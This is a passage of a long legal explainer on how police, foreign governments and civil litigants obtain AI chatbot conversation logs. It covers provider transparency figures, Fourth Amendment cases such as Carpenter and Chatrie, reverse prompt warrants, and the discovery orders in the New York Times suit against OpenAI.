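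The table gives the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published for the second halves of 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's figures for early 2026. A dash means the company's page gives no figure.

| Provider and period | Kind of request | Received | Data provided | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 (75%) | 114 |
| | Content | 13 | 10 (77%) | 17 |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
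| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | — | — |
| | Content | 146 | — | — |
| | Emergency | 28 | — | — |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Content | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 7 (35%) | 55 |
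| | Content | 2 | 2 (100%) | 8 |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's account figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI counts only accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic appears to count every account named in a request. Anthropic also received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. As of late July 2026, it had not listed a report for the first half of that year.

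Google publishes total government requests for user data across its services, so the figures do not show how many concerned Gemini. A warrant for someone's Google account could cover Gemini chats along with email. SpaceXSI gives no figures on its page for police.

Government demands for ChatGPT conversations are still rare. Pfefferkorn notes that more than a tenth of the world's population, over 800 million people, uses ChatGPT every week. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, or about one for every ten million weekly users. But both content and non-content requests grew about elevenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Some of that growth must come from ChatGPT having more users, and some probably comes from more detectives learning to request this data.

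The low share of emergency requests that led to disclosure in late 2025, 10%, is harder to interpret because OpenAI gives no reasons. It may have turned most of them down because the danger was not serious or immediate enough, or it may have found no matching account. Some requests could also have been fake, since criminals have posed as police to get data from other technology companies. The low share could therefore reflect careful screening or a failure to help in real emergencies.

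These tables leave out most of the ways a chat can reach the authorities. They exclude voluntary referrals, of which OpenAI made about 200 in the third quarter of 2026, more than the 146 content requests it received in the previous six months. They also exclude civil subpoenas and OpenAI's reports to NCMEC. Police who find a chat on a suspect's phone may never contact the provider.

The figures also do not show how much data each disclosure contained, which could range from two prompts to three years of daily conversations per account. Neither company reports how many secrecy orders it received or how often it challenged a demand in court.

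Figures for national-security demands are even vaguer, because US law allows companies to publish them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 demands in the second half of 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic reported 0 to 99 demands for all of 2024, using a narrower range that it can publish only after a year's delay. These ranges all include zero, so readers can't tell whether either company received any demands.

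### Demands that cross borders

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, confirms that a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data it controls wherever it stores that data, so American police can demand a chat that such a provider stores in Europe. According to Brookings, Daskal argues that the act changed neither the legal standard nor the process for getting data from these providers, and that people have misread it as a broad new surveillance power.

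A foreign government that wants data from an American company traditionally requests it under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The foreign police send the request to the US Justice Department, which takes it to a federal judge. A request for content must meet American standards, including probable cause. This protects users from weak or political requests, but it can take months, which may be too long in an active investigation.

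The CLOUD Act created a faster route for countries that sign an agreement with the United States, letting their authorities send orders directly to a provider without going through an American judge. As of April 2026, only the UK and Australia had such agreements. British police investigating someone in Leeds could send an order straight to OpenAI's American company, which serves UK users, but they could not use the order to target an American.

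Foreign governments can still ask American providers for user data directly. OpenAI's American company may respond if the demand would legally bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Pfefferkorn explains that American providers can choose to give foreign governments non-content data, but those governments cannot compel them to. To get content, foreign governments generally need a treaty request or a CLOUD Act agreement.

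OpenAI Ireland, a separate company under Irish law, provides ChatGPT to people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It requires Irish authorities to get an order authorised by a judge. Under its January 2026 policy, police from other countries generally have to go through their governments, although the company may sometimes accept a foreign order directly.

It is less clear whether an Irish company can keep a European's chats from American investigators. If OpenAI's American company controls the data, a US warrant might still reach it. But the GDPR generally does not recognise a foreign court's demand for personal data without an international agreement, so OpenAI could face conflicting duties. The Stored Communications Act gives providers 14 days to ask a judge to cancel or change a demand that conflicts with another country's law, but only if that country has a CLOUD Act agreement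 with the United States. France has no such agreement, so OpenAI would have to rely on more general legal arguments for a user in Lyon.

Since August 18, 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have allowed an authority in one member state to send a production order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide revenue if it does not. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, and can extend this by 30.

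A prosecutor can use these orders to identify a user in any criminal investigation. An order for content needs a judge's approval, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Unless both the crime and the suspect are in the issuing country, the issuing authority must also notify the provider's home country, which can object on limited grounds.

The rules cover online services that store or process data for users, but only if storage is a defining part of the service. A court could find that ChatGPT qualifies because it saves conversations until the user deletes them, or that it does not qualify, because people mainly use it to get answers. If it qualifies, a French judge investigating a stabbing in Lyon could order OpenAI Ireland to produce a suspect's chats within ten days. Irish authorities would not have to review the order first, because the crime and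 the suspect were both in France.

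## Whether the US Constitution protects chat logs, and searches for unknown users

If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it requires the detective to get a warrant for recent chats, but Congress could change the Act at any time. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution would give the woman firmer protection, because Congress could not take it away and a judge could exclude evidence that the police obtained by violating it. No court appears to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs, although a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 on phone location data made it more likely that it does.

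### The Katz test and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts once asked mainly whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents had carried out a search when they recorded a gambler's calls with a listening device attached to the outside of a public phone booth, even though they had not entered anything he owned.

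Under *Katz*, the government generally conducts a search when it intrudes on something that a person tried to keep private and that society accepts as reasonably private. The Fourth Amendment limits the detective's reading of the woman's chats only if it counts as a search. If it does, the detective normally needs a warrant, except in emergencies and a few other situations.

In the 1970s the Court made a large exception, now called the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks without a warrant. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it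 in the course of business, and had taken the risk that the banks would pass it on.

Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to phone numbers. A robber was making threatening calls to his victim, and at the police's request the phone company recorded the numbers he dialled from home. The police needed no warrant, because he had voluntarily given them to the company.

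A broad reading of this doctrine would leave chat logs unprotected. The woman chose to send her message to OpenAI, which had told her in its terms that staff might read it. But *Smith v. Maryland* covered only the numbers the man had dialled. The phone company carried his words too, and *Katz* had already protected words spoken on the phone. People therefore can't always lose protection just by sending something through a company.

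### Email and phone location

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his provider without a warrant. The federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee compared email with letters and phone calls, which remain private even though a postal worker can open a letter and an operator could once listen to a call. The court held that the police need a warrant for stored email, although the provider can read it.

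The court added that if an email provider told customers it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their messages, they might no longer have a reasonable expectation of privacy. This qualification could matter for chatbots because OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their users something quite similar.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had used a type of court order that requires less evidence than a warrant to find out which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 that obtaining at least seven days of these records was a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed far more than bank slips or dialled numbers, and because a phone creates them automatically, so its owner does not really share them. The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland* in place.

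Justice Anthony Kennedy, in a dissent joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, wrote that the 1970s cases may not apply when a company holds the "modern-day equivalents" of a person's own papers, and cited *Warshak*, a case about email, as an example.

### Chatrie v. United States

On May 20, 2019, an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He had appeared to be talking on a phone as he approached, so the police got a geofence warrant for data about phones within 150 metres. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case, *Chatrie v. United States*, on June 29, 2026.

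At the time, Google stored users' Location History on its servers, which it no longer does. It first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle. The police then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

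Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, found that all the Court's reasons in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly to Location History. It placed a phone within about 20 metres, could show which floor of a building it was on, and typically recorded 720 positions a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone. The police could also use it to reconstruct anyone's past movements without having suspected that person at the time.

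Kagan's next reason applies more directly to chatbots. Phone users hardly know that cell tower records exist, but many used Location History as a journal, to look up a restaurant or retrace a holiday. She compared Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

The government replied that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that one trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be very private, and that the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. Once the Fourth Amendment applies, it does not matter how much the police find.

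The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by choosing to turn on Location History, since only about a third of Google account holders had done so. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly urged people to turn it on, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location or how it might give the data to the government. Nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something. Kagan concluded that people do not, in the relevant sense, share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

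Gorsuch agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's data but wanted to discard the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text. He asked instead whether the data was Chatrie's property. Google's agreement described the data as "your" information and let Chatrie edit, export and delete it. Google also promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Gorsuch concluded that the data was one of Chatrie's "effects" and that Chatrie did not give it away by leaving it with Google, just as a driver does not give away a car by handing the keys to a valet.

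Alito, in dissent, thought the case was much like *Miller* because Chatrie had voluntarily given information to a company that used it for its own business, including targeted advertising. He also warned that the majority had offered no clear way to tell protected records from unprotected ones, and asked what would happen to Google searches, Amazon purchases and Venmo payments. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Thomas joined only the part of the dissent in which Alito argued that the Court should not have taken the case.

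The Court did not decide whether the geofence warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held that at least the later stages were unlawful, because the police rather than a judge chose whose data to examine more closely. The day after the decision, the Court told two other courts to reconsider geofence rulings, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

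### The argument for requiring a warrant

Supporters of constitutional protection argue that chats are the content of communications, that they reveal private life, and that using a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing to let the police read the conversation. If all of this is true, reading someone's chats is a search and normally requires a warrant. EFF argues by analogy to email, the lawyers on Perkins Coie's panel rely on *Carpenter*, and Best Lawyers, a legal directory, has since applied *Chatrie* to AI.

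#### Chats as content

Few people dispute that a chat contains content. *The Surveillance State*, a polemic by the law firm FRB Law, argues that ChatGPT logs are more personal than email and so should get at least as much warrant protection.

The best argument against protection is probably that chatbots differ from email. An email provider carries a message to someone else, while a chatbot company's own software receives it. Prosecutors could argue that the woman wrote to OpenAI much as a customer writes to a bank, and that the Constitution does not stop a recipient from handing over a letter.

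The woman has a good answer in *Chatrie*. Google also received its users' location data and used it for its own purposes, yet the Court held that users had not truly shared it. A chat history also resembles the records Kagan listed, because people return to old conversations, continue them and use them as drafts or diaries. Under Gorsuch's approach, the woman could point to her ability to delete and export her chats, and to OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, which recognised users' ownership of what they typed and assigned them the output.

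#### What chats reveal

The strongest part of the argument is that chats are revealing, because they often show why a person did something. In *Chatrie*, the government pointed out that a visit to a doctor's office does not show why the person went. If the woman's phone showed that she had visited a shelter, the police would have to guess why, but they would learn the reason from her questions to ChatGPT.

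Whether the Constitution protects a chat log probably doesn't depend on how intimate its contents are, even though many chats are trivial, such as requests to convert recipes to metric. The Supreme Court has rejected a test that depends on whether a particular search turns up anything intimate, and the police cannot know what is in a chat log until they read it.

Prosecutors could still point out that the Court in *Chatrie* ruled only on location. It discussed emails and documents to explain its decision but did not rule on them. Alito wrote that Google searches still fall "squarely within" the third-party doctrine, but he also predicted that the majority's limit to location would not last. Defence lawyers can cite that prediction to argue that the majority's reasoning extends beyond location.

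#### Whether users have a choice

A prosecutor could also argue that nobody has to use a chatbot. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered a similar argument about search engines in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, decided on December 16, 2025.

Police investigating the 2016 abduction and rape of a woman had no suspect. They got a warrant for a week of Google searches and learned that someone had searched for her address twice, hours before the attack, according to TechSpot. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that the internet address used for the searches led them to John Kurtz's home. They watched him, obtained a DNA sample and matched it to the crime.

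Justice David Wecht concluded that Kurtz had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his searches. According to Kim in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*, the central reason is that using the internet is voluntary, while a phone creates location records whether its owner wants them or not. Wecht limited this conclusion to ordinary, unprotected searches, so a user who searched through a VPN might have a better claim to privacy.

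*Kurtz* is weaker authority than it first appears, because Wecht spoke for only three of the seven justices. Chief Justice Todd (2025) agreed only with the result, and Justice Donohue's dissent in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz* (2025) rejected Wecht's view of privacy. Six months later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the distinction between carrying a phone as unavoidable and using its apps as a free choice. That undermines Wecht's reasoning about the federal Constitution, although Pennsylvania can still interpret its own constitution.

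Kagan wrote mainly about phones, so a prosecutor might argue that her reasoning doesn't cover a chat on a laptop. But it would be strange if the woman had a constitutional right when she used the ChatGPT app and lost it when she opened the same conversation on her computer.

#### What the terms warn about

A prosecutor who wanted the woman's chats could also quote the providers, for example by using the consent defence that, according to MediaPost, OpenAI raised in a California privacy suit. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues that AI companies' terms give them broad discretion to disclose chats, and that consumer email has much stronger protection.

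Similar warnings did not defeat Chatrie's claim. Alito noted that Google had told users it could share location data with law enforcement, but the majority focused on what people saw when they turned the feature on. When people sign up for a chatbot, few learn how the police might get their chats, and DuckDuckGo's survey suggests that most never do.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Google's users did not know how much the company was recording about them, while a chatbot user knows exactly what she typed. She can't say that she didn't know OpenAI would receive it, so she has to argue that she didn't expect the police to read it.

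The National Law Review describes a case in which a court found that a chatbot's privacy policy ruled out any reasonable expectation of confidentiality. That ruling concerned attorney-client privilege, which a person can lose by letting almost any outsider see a communication. Fourth Amendment protection is harder to lose. For example, a hotel guest keeps it even though cleaners enter the room every day.

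Human review somewhat weakens the woman's position. *Miller* relied partly on bank employees seeing the records, and *Warshak* suggested that a provider's announced monitoring could end its customers' privacy. But OpenAI's staff read only a small share of chats, and it would be odd if a company's search for child abuse images removed everyone's constitutional protection against the police. A court would probably reach that result only if it read *Warshak* very literally.

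The argument for protecting prompts and outputs now seems stronger than the argument against it. The case for protecting non-content data is weaker. *Chatrie* did not overrule *Smith v. Maryland*, so the police can probably still get the woman's name and payment details without a warrant. Her login addresses are harder to classify. Prosecutors would compare them with dialled numbers, while her lawyer could argue that they show where she was, which might include a shelter.

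### Chatbot rulings since Chatrie

The Congressional Research Service thought in May that *Chatrie* might help settle the question, but as of early December, no court appears to have applied the decision to a chatbot.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley issued the order to release the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats in civil lawsuits, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026). She was deciding whether the public could see the records, so her order does not settle whether the police would have needed a warrant to get them.

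One reason for the lack of rulings is that investigators often get a warrant anyway, so a defendant gains little by proving that one was required. The next major case may therefore be about what a valid warrant for chats must contain, especially when the police don't know whose chats they want.

### Starting from a prompt instead of a suspect

Investigators use a reverse warrant when they have a piece of evidence but no suspect, unlike an ordinary warrant, which they use to look for evidence about someone they already suspect. They use a geofence warrant to find out who was at a certain place, and a keyword warrant to find out who searched for certain words. A reverse prompt warrant orders an AI provider to identify who entered a known prompt.

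Pfefferkorn proposed that name in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, after the first known example became public in Maine in the autumn of 2025.

Homeland Security agents had spent a long time investigating several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material, but they knew the administrator only by an online username. While chatting with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT, described two of his prompts, and shared some or all of the answers. In one prompt, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, an all-powerful character from *Star Trek*.

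The question had nothing to do with the crime, but the agents could use it to find his account. In September 2025 they obtained a warrant that described the account by the Holmes prompt, its approximate date (April 18) and the text of ChatGPT's responses. The warrant ordered OpenAI to provide the user's names, login credentials, session history, internet addresses and other identifying information for April. According to a *Forbes* report that Pfefferkorn cites, it also covered other conversations and payment data.

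OpenAI complied with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government later arrested a suspect.

The answers made the search much more precise. Many people might ask a chatbot about Sherlock Holmes and *Star Trek*, but they would get different replies because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. If the model were equally likely to choose either of two words at each of 40 points in a long answer, a second person asking the same question would have a 1 in 2^40 chance of getting the same answer, or about one in a trillion. Real answers vary less neatly, but a long passage can still identify a conversation almost as reliably as an account number.

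Pfefferkorn considers the warrant properly limited for this reason, and because the agents had good evidence that the person who typed the prompts ran the sites. OpenAI requires the police to identify an account unambiguously, and the two answers arguably did that without naming anyone.

### Asking for everyone who raised a subject

Suppose instead that the woman's sister had told the detective nothing. With no suspect in the stabbing, the detective asks a judge to order OpenAI to identify everyone in the county who asked ChatGPT in March about killing a husband.

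If 100,000 people in the county use ChatGPT and one in 1,000 had such a conversation, OpenAI would give the police 100 names. Assuming there was one attacker, at least 99 of these people did not stab the man, and perhaps none did, since the attacker may never have used ChatGPT. The list would include crime writers, people making jokes and women afraid of their husbands. The Maine warrant was based on evidence linking one particular user to a crime, while this warrant would rely only on what people had discussed.

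A search by subject also works differently from a keyword search. Google can look for an exact street address, but a search for the word "husband" would miss "Some nights I want to kill him". To find that message, OpenAI would have to run a classifier over every conversation in the county, and the classifier would make mistakes. The police would receive the names of people whose conversations it had flagged as being about murder.

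The Fourth Amendment requires warrants to describe specifically what will be searched and seized. This was meant to prevent general warrants, which let officers rummage through many people's belongings for evidence. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a geofence warrant in a mail robbery case was a general warrant. Google had to search 592 million accounts to find the few phones near the crime, and the police could not say whose account they were looking for.

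Taken literally, that reasoning could also invalidate the Maine warrant, because OpenAI presumably had to search a very large number of chats to find the one about Sherlock Holmes, even though it gave the police only one user's data. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* partly supports this, because he thought the search began when the police compelled Google to look through Chatrie's data, before any officer saw the results.

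However, courts will probably treat a precise lookup differently from a broad demand for names. A computer that compares a long passage with stored chats and discloses only an exact match reveals almost nothing about anyone else, while a warrant for everyone who discussed a subject exposes everyone on the resulting list. The Supreme Court has not said whether this difference matters, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* notes that challenges to reverse warrants continue after *Chatrie*.

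The Colorado Supreme Court examined a keyword warrant in *People v. Seymour* (2023). After an arson attack killed five people in a Denver house, the police asked Google who had searched for the address in the 15 days before the fire. The court held that Colorado's constitution protects the privacy of search histories, and that copying them interferes with the user's control over them. It assumed that the warrant was defective because the police had nothing linking any particular account to the fire before the search.

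An address is a fairly narrow search term, since few people outside a family's circle would look up their house. But Pfefferkorn points out that a police search for everyone who looked up an address can include party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that after *Chatrie* the police should need a valid warrant whenever they demand the identities of everyone who searched for something.

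A demand to identify everyone who asked a chatbot about abortion, a protest or immigration status also raises a question of free expression, because it would show the government what people were reading and thinking about. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the US Supreme Court said that judges must apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude" when the First Amendment may protect the material. Colorado's Supreme Court went further in *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton* (2002), a case about a bookshop. It required the police to show a compelling need for a customer's purchase records and gave the shop a hearing before any search.

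A similar hearing would suit broad warrants for prompts, because users can't object when they don't know the police are looking for them. Without a hearing, much depends on whether the provider objects. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant aimed at protesters, and whether prosecutors would look for a judge willing to approve one.

It is also uncertain whether the Stored Communications Act authorises these reverse searches. Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) summarises Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm's argument that it probably doesn't, and that the searches also likely violate the Fourth Amendment. Ohm expects reverse searches to spread to chatbots.

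Reverse warrants can become common quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. A reverse prompt warrant is harder to use because the police first need to learn what someone typed. A subject search doesn't have that limit, so police would probably be more tempted to use it.

### Why an invalid warrant may still produce usable evidence

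When the police violate the Fourth Amendment, a court can exclude the evidence they found. This exclusionary rule is meant to discourage illegal searches, so the Supreme Court recognized a good-faith exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984). The rule generally does not apply when officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proves invalid.

The exception has limits. As Alito summarised them in *Chatrie*, a defendant can still get evidence excluded if officers knowingly or recklessly gave the judge false information, if the judge approved whatever the police asked for, if the application contained almost no supporting facts, or if the warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

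The exception has often meant that defendants persuade a court that their data deserves protection and lose anyway.

| Case | What the police obtained | What they used | Could prosecutors use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warshak* (2010) | Stored emails | Subpoena and court order | Yes, because agents had relied on the Stored Communications Act |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell tower records | Court order | Yes; an appeals court later applied the good-faith exception |
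| *Seymour* (2023) | Google searches for an address | Keyword warrant | Yes, under the good-faith exception |
| *United States v. Smith* (2024) | Google Location History | Geofence warrant | Yes, under the good-faith exception |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | Geofence warrant | The trial court said yes; the appeals court must reconsider |

Chatrie will probably lose too. The trial judge found that the geofence warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says this good-faith exception will almost certainly apply. Alito complained that the ruling would do nothing for Chatrie. Kagan replied that a court may settle the constitutional question first to guide the police in future cases.

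That guidance matters because the clearer the law is, the harder it is to claim good faith. If the detective got the woman's chats with a subpoena before any court had ruled on chatbots, prosecutors could argue that the detective had reasonably relied on the Act's rule for older content, as the agents did in *Warshak*. That argument would be much weaker after a binding ruling that chats require a warrant.

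The first defendant to challenge a broad reverse prompt warrant may face the same problem. If a judge approved a demand to identify every user who discussed killing a husband, a later court could rule that it was a general warrant and still let the jury see the chats. The other users identified would have little remedy, because excluding evidence helps only someone on trial.

The result can differ under state law. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected the good-faith exception under the state constitution in *Commonwealth v. Edmunds* (1991). If that constitution protected chat logs, logs obtained with the same defective warrant could be admissible in federal court but not in Pennsylvania's state courts.

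## Disclosure in civil lawsuits

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private people who sue each other. Suppose nobody attacks the woman's husband, and in May she files for divorce. His lawyer can demand her chats without a warrant or any suspicion of a crime, and could use "Some nights I want to kill him" against her in a custody dispute.

The lawyer would use civil discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records that the other side requests, even if they damage its case. In federal court a request must also be proportional, so the judge weighs the likely value of the records against the burden of producing them, which may include the loss of privacy. State courts, which handle divorces, generally have similar rules. A judge can also issue a protective order, which limits who may see the records and what they may do with them. Anyone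 who violates the order risks being held in contempt of court.

People have to keep relevant records once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. Lawyers call this pause in normal deletion a legal hold. The woman deleted her March conversation on April 1, and if she was already planning the divorce, her husband could accuse her of destroying evidence. Under the federal rules, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the person meant to keep them from the other side. If she deleted the chat because her husband checks her phone, she had a different motive, but it would still have been safer to export a copy for her lawyer first.

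### Asking the user or asking the provider

The husband's lawyer would normally ask the woman herself for her ChatGPT conversations. Discovery covers records that a party controls, and she controls her ChatGPT history because she can open or export it. The Stored Communications Act doesn't help her, because it restricts what providers disclose, not what users disclose from their own messages. She can object that her questions about recipes are irrelevant and withhold anything privileged, but she can't refuse just because a conversation is private.

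If the lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI instead, the Act would probably block the subpoena. OpenAI is not a party to the divorce, and the Act has no exception that lets a provider disclose content in response to a civil subpoena. A California appeals court blocked a subpoena for this reason in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). Apple had subpoenaed the company that hosted a news website's email to find out who had leaked plans for an unreleased product to that site and others.

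When a provider can't release messages without the user's consent, a judge can order the user to give it. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal judge ruled that the city controlled text messages stored by an outside company because the city could consent to their release. The same reasoning would let a family court order a user to consent to the release of her chats if she claimed she could no longer access them.

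The Act also does not protect non-content data from a civil subpoena. The husband's lawyer could ask OpenAI for the wife's login addresses, one of which might belong to a shelter. The wife could ask the judge to block the request if she heard about it in time. If a court decided that the Act does not cover chatbots, the lawyer could try to subpoena the conversations too.

When the provider itself is being sued, however, it has to produce its own relevant records, including its users' chats. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs wanted the chats of one publicly named person, while the plaintiffs in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI wanted millions of conversations from people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

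The Act also has no exception for a provider that is the defendant, but the judge's preservation and production orders of May and November 2025 do not mention the Act. An objection based on it would have faced two problems. The Act may not cover chatbots, and users arguably consent in OpenAI's terms to disclosure of their data when the law requires it.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI trained its models on millions of *Times* articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. Other publishers and authors filed similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles them together. ChatGPT's chat logs matter in these cases because they record what it gave users.

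In January 2025 the news organisations asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages discovery in the case, to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would keep those chats without a court order, and the news organisations had given her figures suggesting there were many. On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI now had to keep deleted and temporary chats indefinitely, when it would normally erase them within 30 days.

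OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider her order to preserve deleted chats, arguing that they would add nothing useful to the tens of billions of chats it had kept and that storing them was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Wang refused on May 16. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who finds a way to read *Times* articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such people delete more chats than others, the copying would look less common in the remaining chats than it was. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

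The inference is plausible but a weak reason to keep everyone's deleted chats. People also delete conversations about illness, sex or a violent husband, probably much more often. Comparing a sample of deleted chats with a sample of surviving ones would show whether the inference is correct. The court later ordered a sampling exercise, but the public version of the filing that describes it omits the results.

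According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, which Wang excluded at a hearing on May 27, or the Edu plan for universities. API customers with zero data retention were also unaffected because OpenAI had no record of their prompts to preserve, while people who had relied on deleting their data had the least protection.

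OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9. OpenAI must still store what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It must also keep preserving new chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites on the plaintiffs' list, wherever the users are. Most of the sites look like small news sites, such as breakinglatest.news, but the list also includes India's *Deccan Herald* and the social network Parler.

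In October 2025, OpenAI said the stored chats dated from April to September of that year, only a small legal and security team could open them, and it was not giving them to anyone "at this time". OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025, but it should not have one that a user in Paris deleted that month.

Even that is uncertain, because the news organisations accuse OpenAI of continuing to delete chats after the May order. OpenAI had told the court that it was doing what it could to comply. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said there was still "an ongoing issue" about whether it had complied.

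### The demand for 20 million conversations

Giving chats to an opposing party is more intrusive than keeping them, and the main dispute over handing them over began in the summer of 2025. By OpenAI's account, the *Times* had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In July the plaintiffs asked for a sample of 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted that number for the time being.

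In October OpenAI changed its position, offering to search the 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. OpenAI's letter to Wang of November 14, 2025 describes the search as partly "n-gram matching", which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article. In its objection to Stein ten days later, OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. If so, fewer than 2,000 were relevant, and handing over the full set would give the plaintiffs' lawyers almost 20 million irrelevant conversations from strangers.

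The plaintiffs reasonably answered that a search for matching words would miss close paraphrases and would let OpenAI choose which evidence its opponents saw. They also needed the irrelevant chats to estimate how common copying was. If ChatGPT copied an article in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten examples, too few for a good estimate. A sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%. The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, also described OpenAI's concern for privacy as a pretext.

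On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that the company had not explained why the protective order and the removal of identifying details were not enough. She also cited music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic in California, where the judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a full sample of five million records. OpenAI objects that Anthropic was willing to produce those records, and that another company's choice should not bind OpenAI's users.

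Wang refused to reconsider, and ruled in December that OpenAI had to comply even while it appealed to Stein. She also extended the order to the authors suing OpenAI. Stein affirmed her decisions on January 5, 2026, for reasons set out in National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He accepted that chats with no copied text could still matter to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted work. He thought Wang had protected users well enough by cutting tens of billions of chats to 20 million, relying on de-identification and keeping the protective order in place. He also found no authority requiring her to choose the least burdensome method.

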